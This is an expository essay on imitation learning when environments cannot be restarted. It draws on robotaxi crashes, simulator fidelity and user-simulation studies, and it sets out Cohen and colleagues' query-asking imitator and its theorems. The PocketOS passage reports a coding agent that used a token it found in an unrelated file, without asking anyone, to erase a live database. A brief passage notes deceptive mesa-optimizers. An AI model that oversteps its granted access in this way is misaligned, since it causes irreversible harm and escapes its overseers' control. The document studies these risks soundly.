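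Cruise ran many driverless taxis in San Francisco. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes a crash involving one of them. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's detection system missed that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Pulling over is usually cautious after a collision, but here it made her injuries worse. Cruise had other cars to replace this one, but replacing it would not have undone her injuries, whatever method the company had used to train it.

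The crash also affected the rest of the fleet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended both of Cruise's permits for driverless cars, with immediate effect and no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Cruise's written report to federal regulators had left out the dragging. The company later admitted filing a false report, paid a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year agreement with prosecutors.

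General Motors, which owned about 90% of Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, and did not mention the crash, so the crash is not a proven cause of the closure. The suspension is a clearer example, because one car's behavior and the company's statements about it took every other driverless Cruise car in California off the road. If each trip is an episode, the later episodes did not start independently of the earlier ones.

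Something similar happened to Waymo in November 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of its cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, points out that the order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. It had also paused them after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed them from late July. So losing a permit is not always permanent, but the company has to win it back within the same history, from a regulator that knows about the earlier failures.

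Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week. If one ride in ten million led a regulator to stop a service of that size for ten weeks, a suspension would come after 20 weeks of operation on average and cancel five million rides. Spread over the ten million rides provided before each suspension, that is an expected loss of half a ride per ride. Treating every ride as a separate episode, with at most one ride to lose, would put the expected loss at one ten-millionth of a ride.

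A fleet still gets some of the benefits of a restart. Trips in different cities on different days are fairly independent samples of ordinary driving, and cars return to the same junctions repeatedly. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles, which nobody could estimate from one car's history. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the figures are hard to interpret because the software and vehicles keep changing, so the miles are not samples from a single policy. The main benefit of restarts that a fleet lacks is a limit on the harm one mistake can do.

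### A new client after each lost one

Selling by email can look more like a series of episodes than driving does. Suppose a company writes to thousands of small businesses that have never heard of it and do not talk to each other. Each first reply is roughly an independent draw from the same distribution, and a clumsy email loses at most one client. The guarantees for restarting environments might then hold approximately, with each client's whole correspondence as one episode. The company still cannot restart within a correspondence, because any later email, even an apology, goes to someone who has read the earlier ones.

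Clients who talk to one another are no longer separate episodes. Suppose each client who has a bad experience puts off r others on average, and each of those puts off r more. The expected number of clients lost through one mistake is

$$1+r+r^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-r}\qquad(r<1).$$

For r = 0.5 that is two clients, and for r = 0.9 it is ten. If r is 1 or more, the sum grows without bound, and only the size of the market limits the damage. A company that sells to a few hundred banks, whose buyers meet at the same conferences, is in much more danger than one whose buyers don't know each other.

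A changing market also links clients. If a competitor halves its prices, every client starts to ask about price, so the next client, though new, is not drawn from the distribution that produced the training data.

A new conversation does not cancel promises made in an old one, either. *When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline had no such policy. It argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. Each chat started a fresh conversation, but the airline was still responsible for what the chatbot had said in an earlier one.

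Vonk also notes that since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make clear when somebody is dealing with an AI system. This complicates the comparison between an imitator and a human sales representative, because Cohen and colleagues' fairness condition requires clients to respond to a message in the same way whoever chose it. The imitator's messages now need a notice that the demonstrator's do not, and some clients may respond to the notice.

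### The simulation argument

If restarts are unavailable in the real world, a simulator might provide them. Written out in full, the argument for training in simulation has five premises:

1. After every history and every action, the simulator gives each possible observation nearly the same probability as the real environment does.
2. Engineers can restart the simulator as often as they like, from the state in which real use will begin.
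3. Each simulated run lasts as long as the real use will.
4. The demonstrator can act, or answer queries, inside the simulator.
5. Methods for episodes then produce an imitator under which simulated events unfold much as they would under the demonstrator.

Real events will therefore unfold in much the same way. Cohen and colleagues agree that an imitator trained in an accurate simulator could be ready for an environment that never restarts, but they doubt that anyone can simulate many real environments accurately enough.

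Even with a perfect simulator, the premises about run length and the demonstrator cause problems. A computer can simulate ten years of correspondence overnight, but a human demonstrator would need ten years to write the emails. If the learner needs 1,000 recordings that each cover the whole period of use, the demonstrator has to work for 10,000 years. Querying isolated steps, as Li and Zhang do, takes far less labour, but their bound on the number of labels still grows in proportion to run length if the cost of recovering from a mistake stays the same.

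### How a small error in the simulator grows

Let μ be the real environment and $\hat\mu$ the simulator. Suppose that, after any history and action, the probabilities they give to any set of next observations differ by at most η. Now run the same policy in both, side by side. While the two histories agree, the policy gives the same action probabilities in both, so one can use the same random draw to pick both actions. One can also draw the two observations jointly so that they differ with probability at most η. The histories therefore still agree after T steps with probability at least $(1-\eta)^T$. If E is any event that the first T steps decide, such as the loss of a client, then

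$$\big|P^{\pi}_{\hat\mu}(E)-P^{\pi}_{\mu}(E)\big|\;\le\;1-(1-\eta)^T\;\le\;T\eta.$$

For η = 0.001, the bound Tη is 0.1 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps it reaches 1, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The more exact expression in the middle is then 0.63, which still allows an event that never happens in the simulator to happen in reality 63% of the time.

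A simple example attains this worst case. Suppose one real email in 1,000 offends a client so badly that the client never writes again, and the simulator is perfect except that it leaves this possibility out. After 1,000 emails, 63% of real clients are gone, while no simulated client is lost. Someone comparing the simulator with reality one email at a time would probably have to read hundreds of emails to notice the difference.

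To keep the difference below 0.01 over 1,000 steps, η has to be about 0.00001 or less. To check this when the simulator leaves out a disaster, engineers need about 300,000 real steps without seeing one to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in 100,000 steps. That is 300 times the number of steps they wanted to simulate, and it assumes that the chance of disaster is the same at every step. A danger that appears only after a client has been with the company for three years would not show up in 300,000 emails to new clients.

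The bound can also be much too pessimistic. If the observations are camera images, a simulator that renders a parked lorry in the wrong shade of grey has a large η, although the error may not change how any car drives. Measuring η on pixels is therefore of little use for driving, and researchers usually test whether simulated images lead to the same decisions as real ones.

### Simulated roads

Older driving simulators, such as CARLA, work like video games, with roads and vehicles built by designers. Many newer ones are world models, neural networks that learn from recordings to generate what the cameras would see next, given what the car does. Because the scene responds to the car, the driving program can depart from the recording. Engineers call this closed-loop simulation. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can start from a real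 event and continue it with generated camera and lidar images. One demonstration shows a Waymo car avoiding a vehicle going the wrong way.

Some measurements of realism are encouraging. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares what a driving program plans when it sees a real image and when it sees the simulator's version of the same image. The program made the same choice between going and stopping on 99.0% of frames, and its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres. When the researchers replayed what the human driver had done in each of 90 recorded events, the simulated car got through all of them, so the simulator itself was not causing failures. But disagreement on 1% of frames adds up over a long drive. If the disagreements were independent, only 37% of 100-frame stretches would be free of them. In practice they probably cluster in difficult scenes, and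 the program can often correct a wrong choice a moment later.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares whole drives. The researchers ran the same driving system three times on a real road, three times in plain CARLA, and three times in CARLA with images from a 3D reconstruction of the real scene. The car's path in CARLA was closer to its real-road path with the reconstructed images than without them.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) tested whether a simulator can distinguish better driving programs from worse ones. Xiaomi ran six versions of its program in its world model and on real vehicles, and reports that the rankings matched, with correlations of 0.88 for dangerous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking. This is useful evidence, but with only six versions, a standard 95% confidence interval for the weaker correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. A correct ranking also doesn't establish the actual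 accident rate, because a simulator could rank all six versions correctly while making each look ten times safer than it is.

Xiaomi's team also trained a driving program by trial and error inside the world model. It collided in 0.4% of 1,000 test scenes, compared with 1.2% for the better of two existing programs. But the test scenes were also simulated, so a program that had learned to exploit errors in the world model could have scored well.

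Accuracy falls as the simulation gets longer. Xiaomi's team measured image quality with a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. With six cameras, the score was 19.6 for videos of 21 frames and 58.9 for videos of 211 frames. *HelloWorld* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid in closed-loop simulation because the driving program reacts to generated images and the world model builds on its own earlier output, so both move steadily away from anything in the recordings. This is the compounding error of behaviour cloning, but it affects the simulator as well as the driver.

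Another difficulty is that other road users in *Beyond the Benchmark* follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does. *DriveE2E* (2025) also replays recorded paths, reproducing 15 real intersections and 800 recorded traffic scenes in CARLA to test five driving programs trained by imitation. Replay keeps the traffic authentic, but recorded drivers will not brake for the simulated car. *WorldOcc* (2026) makes the same criticism of NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that uses short replays, and offers a simulator in which traffic behavior is learned.

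Simulating traffic that reacts requires a model of how people drive, and imitation learning is one way to get one. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) trains its simulated drivers on recordings of real ones, then compares 1,715 simulated vehicles with their recorded counterparts on measures such as how close they come to colliding. The simulation argument is partly circular here, because engineers want a simulator to train a reliable imitator but need reliable imitators of everyone else on the road to build it. Each run lasts 12 half-second steps, or six seconds. With η = 0.001, an error could change the probability of an event by only about 1% over 12 steps, so the demands on the simulated drivers are modest.

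Driving simulators are therefore already useful for comparing programs and for practising dangerous moments that last a few seconds. They are much further from reproducing a car's whole working life. Waymo announced its world model in February 2026, but its cars still entered construction zones in the following months, even after the company had taken corrective action. These simulators also model the scene around the car, which leaves out some lasting effects of a crash, such as a regulator's response to earlier incidents.

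### Simulated customers

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "no simulation could anticipate the many diverse needs of clients". Since then, developers have come to routinely train and test customer-service agents with language models playing the customer, usually without checking how closely these simulated customers resemble real people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes direct comparisons as scarce.

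Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a large one. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, and had 451 people play the customer in place of the usual language model. The people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. A score from 0 to 100 combined six measures of resemblance, including how the customers talked, how they rated the agent and how often the agent succeeded. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

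The simulated customers were generally more patient and better organised than real ones. They gave all the details at once and seldom complained. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the models tested.

| Share of customer turns that were | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

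Such customers are easier to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Both figures measure the same event under the same policy, so the bound above gives a minimum for the simulator's error η. If a conversation has ten customer turns, a gap of 14 percentage points means that η is at least about 1.5% per turn, ignoring sampling error. At that rate, the bound would allow a gap of 78 percentage points after 100 turns. Some of the difference may have arisen because the people were also playing a part and may have forgotten some of their instructions.

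Neither prompting nor special training solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings to make one model act more like a real customer. Some of its habits improved, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or other people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Because of that exception, the strongest models now available, which came out after the study, may do better.

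*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Its simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions, and the paper calls them unreliable stand-ins for human users. A company that sells in several countries would need to check its simulator in each one.

The 2022 remark is out of date about variety, since a language model can invent a hospital that needs its software to work offline, or a client whose budget disappears halfway through the year, without a script. But the remark is still a reason to doubt the simulation argument, which requires the invented clients to have the right needs with the right frequencies, and to react as real clients would over a relationship that may last for years. The experiments do not come close to testing this. In τ-bench, both the people and the models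 received a written description of what the customer wanted, so the comparison is about how customers express a need, and the simulators fell short even there. These results do not show that an accurate simulation is impossible, but "no simulation could" was a stronger claim than Cohen and colleagues needed.

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for quick, repeatable comparisons of many agents. They suggest that developers then give a smaller set of tasks to real people and check whether the agents rank in the same order. This would catch many of a sales agent's recurring mistakes before any client saw them, but the company still couldn't start over with a client it had already offended.

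### Actions that nobody can take back

Companies that use software agents in live systems rely mainly on backups, undo functions and human approval. None of these restarts the environment, and each covers only certain kinds of action.

A backup can restore data that an agent has deleted or changed, provided the agent cannot damage the backup too. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a practice copy of a system where mistakes are supposed to do no harm. It ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it without asking anyone. It found a token for the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to erase the volume that held the live database.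 The backups were stored close by. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), and the agent then apologised.

The operator could have started a fresh copy of the agent in moments, but the volume would still have been missing. The company could restart the staging part of the environment, but the token let the agent act outside it. A simulator or sandbox allows real restarts only if it contains everything the agent can reach.

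Undo functions may also do less than users expect. Bartak (2026), in *“Canceled” Doesn’t Mean It Didn’t Happen*, written for a software company, distinguishes cancelling, restoring and compensating. Cancelling a task stops the steps that have not yet happened. Restoring a file brings back an earlier version, but the program has to check at the moment of writing that nobody has edited the file since, or it may erase a colleague's later work. Compensating means taking a new action to make up for the old one, such as issuing a refund or apologizing. Once an email has gone out, only compensation is possible. If the agent does not know whether a message went out, Bartak recommends recording that uncertainty, checking with the email service and blocking any automatic second attempt, because the agent cannot take back a duplicate offer once the client has read it.

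Compensation is an attempt at recovery, in the terms used for robots that reset themselves. Whether it works depends on the client, and no engineer can guarantee that an apology will restore trust.

Human approval lets a person catch mistakes before they do damage. The agent drafts an email or proposes a deletion, and a person decides whether it goes ahead. In a related arrangement, Waymo's remote staff can step in when a car runs into difficulty. Approval protects the client only if the software prevents the agent from sending email without it. In September 2026, a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026). Whether or not that claim is true, an agent with direct access to an email account can send a message that nobody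 has read.

Approval also lets some mistakes through. Suppose a sales agent drafts 200 emails a day, one in 100 would seriously offend the client, and the reviewer catches 90% of those. The reviewer reduces the number of offensive emails sent from two a day to about one every five days, but has to read all 200 drafts each day, 198 of them harmless.

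## A guarantee for an imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that involves the demonstrator only some of the time, and they proved guarantees for it in environments that never restart. The imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator. If the plausible ones agree about how likely each action is, it acts alone. The more they disagree, the more likely it is to hand the step to the demonstrator. Each action the demonstrator takes makes some candidates less plausible, so the imitator asks for help less and less often.

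### How the imitator chooses an action

The designers first choose a list Π of candidate policies. The list may be infinite, as long as it is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each candidate π has a positive prior weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1. For example, the list could contain every program that computes action probabilities in time proportional to the length of the history, with the weight halving for each extra bit of program length. Candidates may act at random and depend on the entire history. The theorems require only that the demonstrator's true policy, $\pi^d$, is on the list.

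At each step t, the imitator does four things:

1. It computes each candidate's posterior weight, which combines the prior weight with the evidence from the demonstrator's actions so far.
2. It ranks the candidates by posterior weight and forms a "top set". A candidate belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
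3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with whatever is left over it queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

If $D_t$ is the set of steps before t at which the demonstrator chose the action, the posterior weight of candidate π is

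$$w_t(\pi)=\frac{w(\pi)\prod_{k\in D_t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})}{\sum_{\pi'\in\Pi}w(\pi')\prod_{k\in D_t}\pi'(a_k\mid h_{<k})}.$$

The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The imitator's own actions are not evidence about the demonstrator, because the imitator draws them from probabilities it has already computed, and they would be just as likely whichever candidate were true. If it counted them as evidence, it would grow more confident without learning anything about the demonstrator.

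If $\Pi_t$ is the top set at step t, the probability that the imitator takes action a itself is

$$m_t(a)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_t}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}),$$

and the probability of a query is

$$\theta(h_{<t})=1-\sum_a m_t(a).$$

Suppose five candidates have posterior weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. With α = 0.1, the top set contains the first three. The third qualifies because 0.15 is about 16% of the top three's combined weight of 0.95, while the fourth doesn't because 0.04 is only about 4% of the top four's combined weight. With α = 0.01, all five qualify. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, so it queries more. Since no candidate outweighs those ranked above it, the top set never has more than 1/α members, even if the list of candidates is infinite.

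As long as the true policy is in the top set, taking the lowest probability ensures that the imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action, though it may underestimate this.

The idea came from a reward-seeking agent that Cohen and Hutter (2020) described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. That agent considers the most plausible models of its environment, enough to cover, say, 95% of its posterior weight. It follows the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models, and sometimes defers to a mentor. The 2022 imitator applies the same pessimism to models of the demonstrator and does not need to model the environment.

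### A small case

Suppose there are two possible actions and two candidates in the top set. Candidate A gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and candidate B gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

| | First action | Second action | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Candidate B | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Imitator acting alone | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All actions taken, if A is true | 0.61 | 0.39 | |
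| All actions taken, if B is true | 0.52 | 0.48 | |

The last two rows include the demonstrator's answers. If A is true, the first action happens with probability 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.61 and the second with probability 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39. The second action is then 1.3 times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator always acted, and the first is less likely. If B is true, the first action is 1.3 times as likely. In general, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, because the imitator itself chooses each action with at most the demonstrator's probability, and queries add θ times that probability.

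Each answer changes the weights. If A and B start with equal weights and the demonstrator takes the first action, A's weight rises to 7/11, or about 64%. If the demonstrator takes the second action, A's weight falls to 1/3. Neither answer rules out a candidate, as it might if the candidates were deterministic, so the imitator must gather evidence gradually. If A is true, α = 0.001 and the candidates make the same predictions at every step, B drops out of the top set after about 38 answers on average, which takes about 125 steps because the imitator queries at 30% of them. After that, it acts without querying, using exactly A's probabilities.

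A more common Bayesian method is to average the candidates' predictions, weighted by their plausibility. The difference matters most for actions that the demonstrator would never take. A candidate might match a sales representative perfectly for a year but predict that today she will send her largest client an insulting email. If this candidate has 1% of the weight and the others rule out such an email, an imitator that samples from the average sends it with probability 1%. Under the minimum rule, the imitator cannot send it by itself as long as the true policy is in the top set. It queries her instead, and her answer eliminates the bad candidate.

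Protection against candidates like this was one motive for the work. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the online post that announced it, presents the theorems as a limit on what a "mesa-optimizer" could accomplish, here meaning a model that arises inside a learning system, pursues its own aims, and might predict accurately until it had a chance to do damage.

### The travel agency

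Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation. The demonstrator is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, she answers yes or no to four questions: whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. She answers at random because clients like variety, and the probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and question. With three possible values for each of the 12 probabilities, there are 3¹² = 531,441 candidate policies.

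A client leaves for good if they decide that the agency no longer understands their taste. In the simulation, this happens when some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations the client received more than 100 times as well as the right set does. A single recommendation of a restaurant without a Michelin star is enough to lose a client who always wants one.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps (about 1.5% of steps) over 20 runs with different random seeds. On most steps no client needed a restaurant and all the candidates agreed that there was nothing to do, so the imitator queried the demonstrator about a larger share of the actual requests, roughly 4%. No client left in any of the runs.

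At step 1,000 of one run, the imitator was still cautious. For one client, the leading candidate gave a set of four answers a probability of 2/9. Other candidates in the top set gave probabilities from 1/9 to 4/9, so the imitator would choose these answers by itself with probability 1/9. The candidates that lowered the probability from 2/9 to 1/9 were about four million times less plausible than the leader, but α was so small that they still belonged to the top set.

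The minimum rule also explains why the imitator did not lose a client by forgetting a Michelin star. If the client always wants a star, the true policy gives zero probability to restaurants without one. While that policy is in the top set, the minimum probability for those restaurants is also zero, so the imitator never picks them. An imitator that guessed from a few early answers that the client wanted a star two times in three would have lost the client within a few requests.

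This is a demonstration on an easy problem, since the true policy was on the list and each client's preferences never changed. Twenty runs without a loss are also compatible with a loss probability of up to about 14% per run, at 95% confidence. However, the simulation does make an irreversible mistake possible, and the imitator had no practice agency where it could make that mistake first.

### A limit on queries

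Theorem 1 limits the query probability over the imitator's whole life. If $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions and

$$s=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right),$$

then

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta(h_{<t})^3\right]\le s.$$

The sum runs over infinitely many steps but has a finite expected value, so the query probability cannot stay above any fixed positive level forever. For example, the expected number of steps at which it exceeds 0.1 is at most 1,000s, because each such step adds more than 0.001 to the sum.

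The imitator may still make infinitely many queries. If the query probability were $1/\sqrt t$ at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over an infinite run, while the expected number of queries would be about 2,000 in the first million steps and would go on growing. The theorem does limit how fast it can grow. The average of θ is never larger than the cube root of the average of θ³, so the expected number of queries in t steps is at most

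$$s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}.$$

When the run is eight times as long, this limit is only four times as large, so the share of steps that need the demonstrator tends to zero as runs get longer.

### Why the bound is cubic

The proof starts with an easier problem, in which a program predicts a sequence and sees every symbol. Cohen and colleagues show that if the program predicts with a weighted average of the top n candidates, the expected sum of its squared errors over an infinite sequence is at most 6/w + 3, where w is the true model's prior weight. They then work out the error of each candidate in the top set by comparing the average of the top n with that of the top n − 1. Because the nth candidate has at least a fraction α of the combined weight, its squared error can be larger than those of the averages by a factor of order 1/α². There are at most 1/α such candidates, so adding up their errors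 gives the factor α⁻³.

If all the candidates in the top set predict nearly correctly, they must also nearly agree. The same argument therefore bounds the sum of θ², where θ is one minus the total of the lowest probabilities that any candidate in the set gives each symbol. In this easier problem the bound would be quadratic.

The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which it does with probability θ, so the proof limits the sum of θ × θ² instead. If the candidates disagree by 0.1, a single answer reduces the total disagreement that can still occur by something of order 0.1², or 0.01. But the imitator gets an answer at only one step in ten, so the average reduction per step is of order 0.001. Small disagreements last longer in this setting because each answer is less informative and answers are rarer.

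The dependence on 1/w comes from relying on the leading candidates. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) compares predictions from the single most plausible candidate with predictions averaged over all of them. With averaging, the expected sum of squared errors is at most ln(1/w), which is about 7 for a true model with a prior weight of one in a thousand. With the single most plausible candidate, the paper proves that the sum can be of order 1/w, or about a thousand. Intuitively, hundreds of wrong candidates may each rank first in turn and make one error, while the average stays close to the majority prediction, which is right every time. Cohen and colleagues adapted the proof for the single most plausible candidate to the top few. They do not know whether the power of α in their bound can be reduced.

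### Keeping the true policy in the top set

An imitator that rarely asks is useful only if it also acts like the demonstrator. That depends on the true policy staying in the top set, and Theorem 2 gives the probability that it always does:

$$P\big(\pi^d\in\Pi_t\text{ for all }t\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}.$$

If α is one thousandth of the true policy's prior weight, the chance that the true policy ever drops out is at most one in a thousand, however long the run is. If the prior weights in the travel agency were equal, that chance was at most about five in a billion.

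The proof tracks 1/w, where w is now the true policy's current weight. In the small case with A true and equal weights, 1/w starts at 2. After a query it becomes 11/7 with probability 0.7 or 3 with probability 0.3, and the average is 0.7 × 11/7 + 0.3 × 3 = 2. A single query can lower the true policy's weight, but 1/w does not rise on average. When the imitator acts alone, the weights stay the same.

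The quantity 1/w therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. A gambler who starts with 2 coins and cannot go into debt has at most a 2% chance of ever holding 100, because a higher chance would raise the average holding above 2. Likewise, if 1/w starts at $1/w(\pi^d)$, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most $\alpha/w(\pi^d)$. Until it does, the true policy has more than a fraction α of the total weight, which is enough to keep it in the top set.

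This has to hold at every step, because the imitator may not be able to recover from a single failure. If A is true in the small case but an unlucky series of answers pushes it out of the top set, only B is left. The imitator then never queries again, so it gets no more evidence and acts like B forever.

### Acting more and more like the demonstrator

Write E for the event that the true policy always stays in the top set. Theorem 3 shows that, given E, the imitator's own action probabilities approach the demonstrator's:

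$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\sum_a\big|m_t(a)-\pi^d(a\mid h_{<t})\big|\Big)^3\;\middle|\;E\right]\;\le\;\frac{s}{1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)}.$$

This follows almost directly from Theorem 1. When the true policy is in the top set, the imitator's probability for each action is at most the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's probabilities add up to 1 and the imitator's add up to 1 − θ, where θ is the query probability, so the shortfalls add up to θ. In the small case with A true, the shortfalls are 0.3 and 0. The imitator's distance from the demonstrator therefore equals its query probability, so any limit on one also applies to the other. The imitator can also compute how far it may be from the demonstrator without knowing which candidate is true.

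Accuracy in the long run would not be enough without restarts, since an early error may have permanent effects. Theorem 4 therefore compares the probabilities of whole histories from the first step. It assumes that the environment is fair and that the demonstrator, too, ignores who chose earlier actions. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each history is under the imitator than under the demonstrator, and averages over the histories that the imitator produces. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For the first t steps, and with both distributions conditional on E,

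$$\mathrm{KL}_t\;\le\;\frac{s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{\big(1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)\big)^2}-\log\big(1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)\big).$$

The divergence over a whole history is a sum of contributions from single steps. Each contribution is at most θ, because no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator, and log(1 + θ) is at most θ. The sum of the query probabilities is at most $s^{1/3}t^{2/3}$ in expectation, which gives the main term. The denominator and the last term account for the condition that the true policy stays in the top set.

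A single step may contribute much less than θ. In the small case with A true, it contributes 0.018, while θ is 0.3. But the estimate in the proof can also be almost exact. Suppose the demonstrator takes some action with probability 0.01 and another candidate gives that action probability 0. The candidate gives every other action at least as high a probability as the demonstrator does, with the same relative odds. Then θ is 0.01 and the step contributes about 0.0095.

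The theorem shows that the average divergence per step tends to zero, but the total may grow without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the two distributions over long histories will be close. The divergence is also asymmetric. When it is finite, it rules out histories that are possible under the imitator but impossible under the demonstrator. It doesn't rule out histories that are possible only under the demonstrator, so the imitator may fail to do some things that the demonstrator would have done.

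### Unlikely events stay unlikely

Theorem 5 is about single events, such as the loss of an important client. Let B be any event that depends only on the first t steps, and let $p_d$ be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let $p_i$ be the probability that, when the imitator acts, B happens and the true policy stays in the top set. The theorem, which again assumes fairness, gives an upper bound on $p_i$ in terms of $p_d$.

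At each step, the imitator can make an action at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator would, where θ is the query probability at that step, and these factors multiply across steps. If the query probabilities at three steps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 whatever happens, an event that depends on those steps can be at most 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ 1.7 times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. If the query probability stayed at 0.3 for ten steps, the limit would be almost 14. The product of the factors is at most e raised to the sum of the query probabilities, so the guarantee depends on that sum not growing too fast.

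Theorem 1 limits the sum only on average over all runs, and the runs in which B happens may be unusual. For example, a company may be most likely to lose a client after a series of strange requests, and strange requests are also where the candidates are most likely to disagree. If these runs have a total probability of $p_i$, the average sum of θ³ within them can be as large as $s/p_i$ without violating Theorem 1. The average sum of θ within them is then at most $t^{2/3}(s/p_i)^{1/3}$, and so

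$$p_i\;\le\;p_d\,\exp\!\left(t^{2/3}\Big(\frac{s}{p_i}\Big)^{1/3}\right).$$

Since $p_i$ appears on both sides, Cohen and colleagues solve for it and obtain

$$p_i\;\le\;\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,p_d}-3\log\log\!\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,p_d^{1/3}}\Big)\right)^3}.$$

As $p_d$ gets smaller, the limit on $p_i$ falls towards zero, but slowly, roughly as the inverse cube of log(1/$p_d$). Once $p_d$ is extremely small, squaring it (for example, from $10^{-1000}$ to $10^{-2000}$) divides the limit by about eight, if t and s stay the same. If the demonstrator would never cause B, $p_i$ is exactly zero. To get the total probability of B under the imitator, one has to add the chance that the true policy leaves the top set, which is at most $\alpha/w(\pi^d)$.

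The theorem does not require its users to define a loss or list in advance the events they want to avoid. The same inequality applies to every event that is unlikely when the demonstrator acts, including events nobody has thought of. It also applies to good events, so an imitator is unlikely to make a discovery that its demonstrator would almost certainly have missed.

### What was new in 2022

Cohen and colleagues describe these as the first formal results for an imitator whose environment does not restart, and the first that do not depend on a limit on losses. The imitator has no separate training period. It starts in the real environment with only its list of candidates, asks almost all the time at first if they disagree strongly, and gradually takes over. If clients raise a new topic after three years, candidates that have agreed until then may begin to disagree, and the imitator will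 then go back to asking.

They also present the theorems as the first finite error bounds for an agent in a general environment. Earlier results for such environments held only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter, for instance, proved that their pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring tends to zero, but they did not say how long either takes. However, that agent learns to seek reward, which is a harder problem than imitation.

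Queries help with problems that defeat other learners, such as Heaven or Hell. Suppose the top set contains two candidates, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. The lowest probability they assign to each action is zero, so the imitator is certain to ask before its first move.

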